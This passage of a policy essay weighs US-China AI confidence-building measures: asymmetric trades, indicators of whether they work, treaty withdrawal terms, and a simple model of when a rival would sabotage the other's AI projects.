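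The case for limits is strongest if one country could gain a decisive lead within months, or if developers are likely to lose control of their AI. Mazarr counts better control of AI as part of resilience, but the plan gives a rival no firm way to check that control. The case for resilience is stronger if progress is gradual and verification stays weak. Resilience also requires much less from Congress and the Chinese leadership, so it is more likely to happen.

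### When one side is ahead

The United States and China would not enter an agreement as equals. Goldstein and Salib argue that coming second in an AI race could mean annihilation if war broke out, so the country behind has more to fear. It also has reason to suspect that reassurance is a trap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer mentions American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart in Beijing, who replies that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

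Identical obligations would affect the United States and China unequally. Because the United States leads in AI, a Chinese inspector in an American data center would probably see more advanced work than an American inspector in a Chinese one. But Washington would learn more from a list of Chinese sites than Beijing would from an American one, because the United States already publishes building permits and company accounts, while China publishes much less. It might be fairer for the two countries to exchange different measures.

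| The United States gives | China gives | Why it could be fair | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notices of its largest training runs | A list of data centers and chip sources | Each side supplies what the other finds hardest to see | The notices expire, but the list doesn't |
| A promise not to threaten China's survival, backed by new laws | A promise not to sabotage American AI projects | Each side gives up the act the other fears most | Hacking is hard to prove, and a breach by a dominant state may come too late to punish |
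| Chip exports in monthly batches | Inspectors where the chips are installed | Either side can stop as quickly as the other | Delivered chips stay in China if the inspectors have to leave |

Deals don't have to be symmetrical. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. But each side's contribution has to depend on the other's, because a government can't bargain with something it has already given away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that President Trump agreed to sell China advanced AI chips and didn't seem to get anything in return.

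Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might get China to sign, but it would also support the suspicion that the United States uses its advantages to subjugate others. Offering chips or medical benefits that Washington could withdraw would give it some of the same leverage without supporting that suspicion.

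Private companies complicate any exchange because they hold most of the information. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met Beijing's demand that the United States regulate its own companies first. It describes a secret federal system that amounts to licensing for leading American models, and an Illinois law that will require independent audits of such models from January 2028. But a secret system can't reassure Beijing much. Godek and Elmgren would include company representatives in the working groups of their proposed incident dialogue, which would at least involve people who know the facts.

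Companies can also undercut their own government's assurances. An Anthropic essay on AI leadership in 2028 argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese analyst who regards American companies as arms of the state would read the essay as US policy.

### Signs that it is working

The absence of an attack is very weak evidence that the measures work. If the chance of an attack without any measures were 2% a year, there would still be about a 90% chance of five years without one. Governments therefore have to look for earlier signs, most of which are ambiguous.

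Official statements are the easiest sign of progress to track. After the May 2026 summit, Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result, while Washington had issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, both governments mentioned the dialogue in their public accounts of the next summit, a modest sign of progress. Vague language, such as the November understanding on keeping humans in military decisions, is a much weaker sign. It would be a better sign if, when the arrangement was unpopular, a Chinese official defended it to a Chinese audience or an American president defended it to Congress.

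A rival's spying is harder to interpret, because an increase could mean that the rival is checking declarations, which the arrangement should encourage. The spies' targets matter more than their number. Attempts to count chips or learn test scores are consistent with verification, but attempts to enter a data center's cooling controls suggest preparation for sabotage. A sudden drop in detected spying could mean that the rival has become more trusting or that its spies have become better at hiding.

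Military plans are also poor evidence by themselves, since armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. American officials drew up plans to bomb China's nuclear sites in the 1960s and didn't use them. Spending and training are better evidence. A rival that practiced strikes on mock data centers, or bought weapons suited only to such strikes, would be taking the option seriously. Pressure short of war is especially hard to interpret. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* notes that Washington finds Beijing's "grey zone" tactics destabilizing partly because they are hard to read as signals.

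The number of calls on an incident channel can be misleading. Silence could mean that nothing has happened or that nobody trusts the line, and frequent calls could come from a government looking for weaknesses. Better measures are how quickly each side answers, how many questions it answers fully, and whether the answers prove true. The most useful test is whether the line still works during a dispute about something else, such as tariffs or Taiwan, because earlier American calls to Beijing went unanswered during such disputes.

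The two governments could agree in advance to hold a yearly review in which each privately tells the other which measures have changed its assessment and which have not. Otherwise, a government might learn only from an attack that its assurances had failed. Either side could lie, but an official who says a measure is useless has little reason to lie.

### Leaving without starting a war

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the departing country would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad. Afterward, the remaining members could still use sabotage or military force against it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

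This protects the countries that stay, but a government that would lose its AI industry by leaving openly has a reason to cheat in secret or never join. Penalties may not work either, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions. Even before a country leaves, the draft treaty makes cheating hard to investigate. Governments must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, but a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself.

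An arrangement that only provides transparency could have gentler withdrawal rules. Six months' notice of withdrawal would cover the whole 150-day sample training run. Notices and inspections would continue during those months and end with a final chip count. Separate agreements for each measure would let some survive when others fail, as missile launch notices did after Russia stopped sending data under New START. The incident channel should be the last measure to end.

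A failed arrangement can leave both governments worse off than if they had never tried, because a rival keeps what it has learned. In the earlier example, a rival attacked if p × s, its estimate of the danger times the chance that sabotage would work, was above 5%.

| Stage | p | s | p × s | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 9% | 50% | 4.5% | Hold back |
| While the arrangement lasts | 5% | 60% | 3% | Hold back |
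| After it collapses | 9% | 60% | 5.4% | Attack |

Even if the rival is no more suspicious after the arrangement collapses than it was at the start, it now knows enough to attack. It would probably be more suspicious, since somebody broke it off. Barnett and Scher similarly expect that an agreement could lead to threats of sabotage if one side caught the other cheating.

A government can guard against this by asking what would happen if all the reassurance disappeared and the disclosures remained. In this example, it could safely reveal details that raised s to 55%, but not to 56%. If the rival was already close to attacking, the government might accept more risk, because doing nothing would also be dangerous. Otherwise, it should hold back any detail that is safe to share only while the two sides trust each other.
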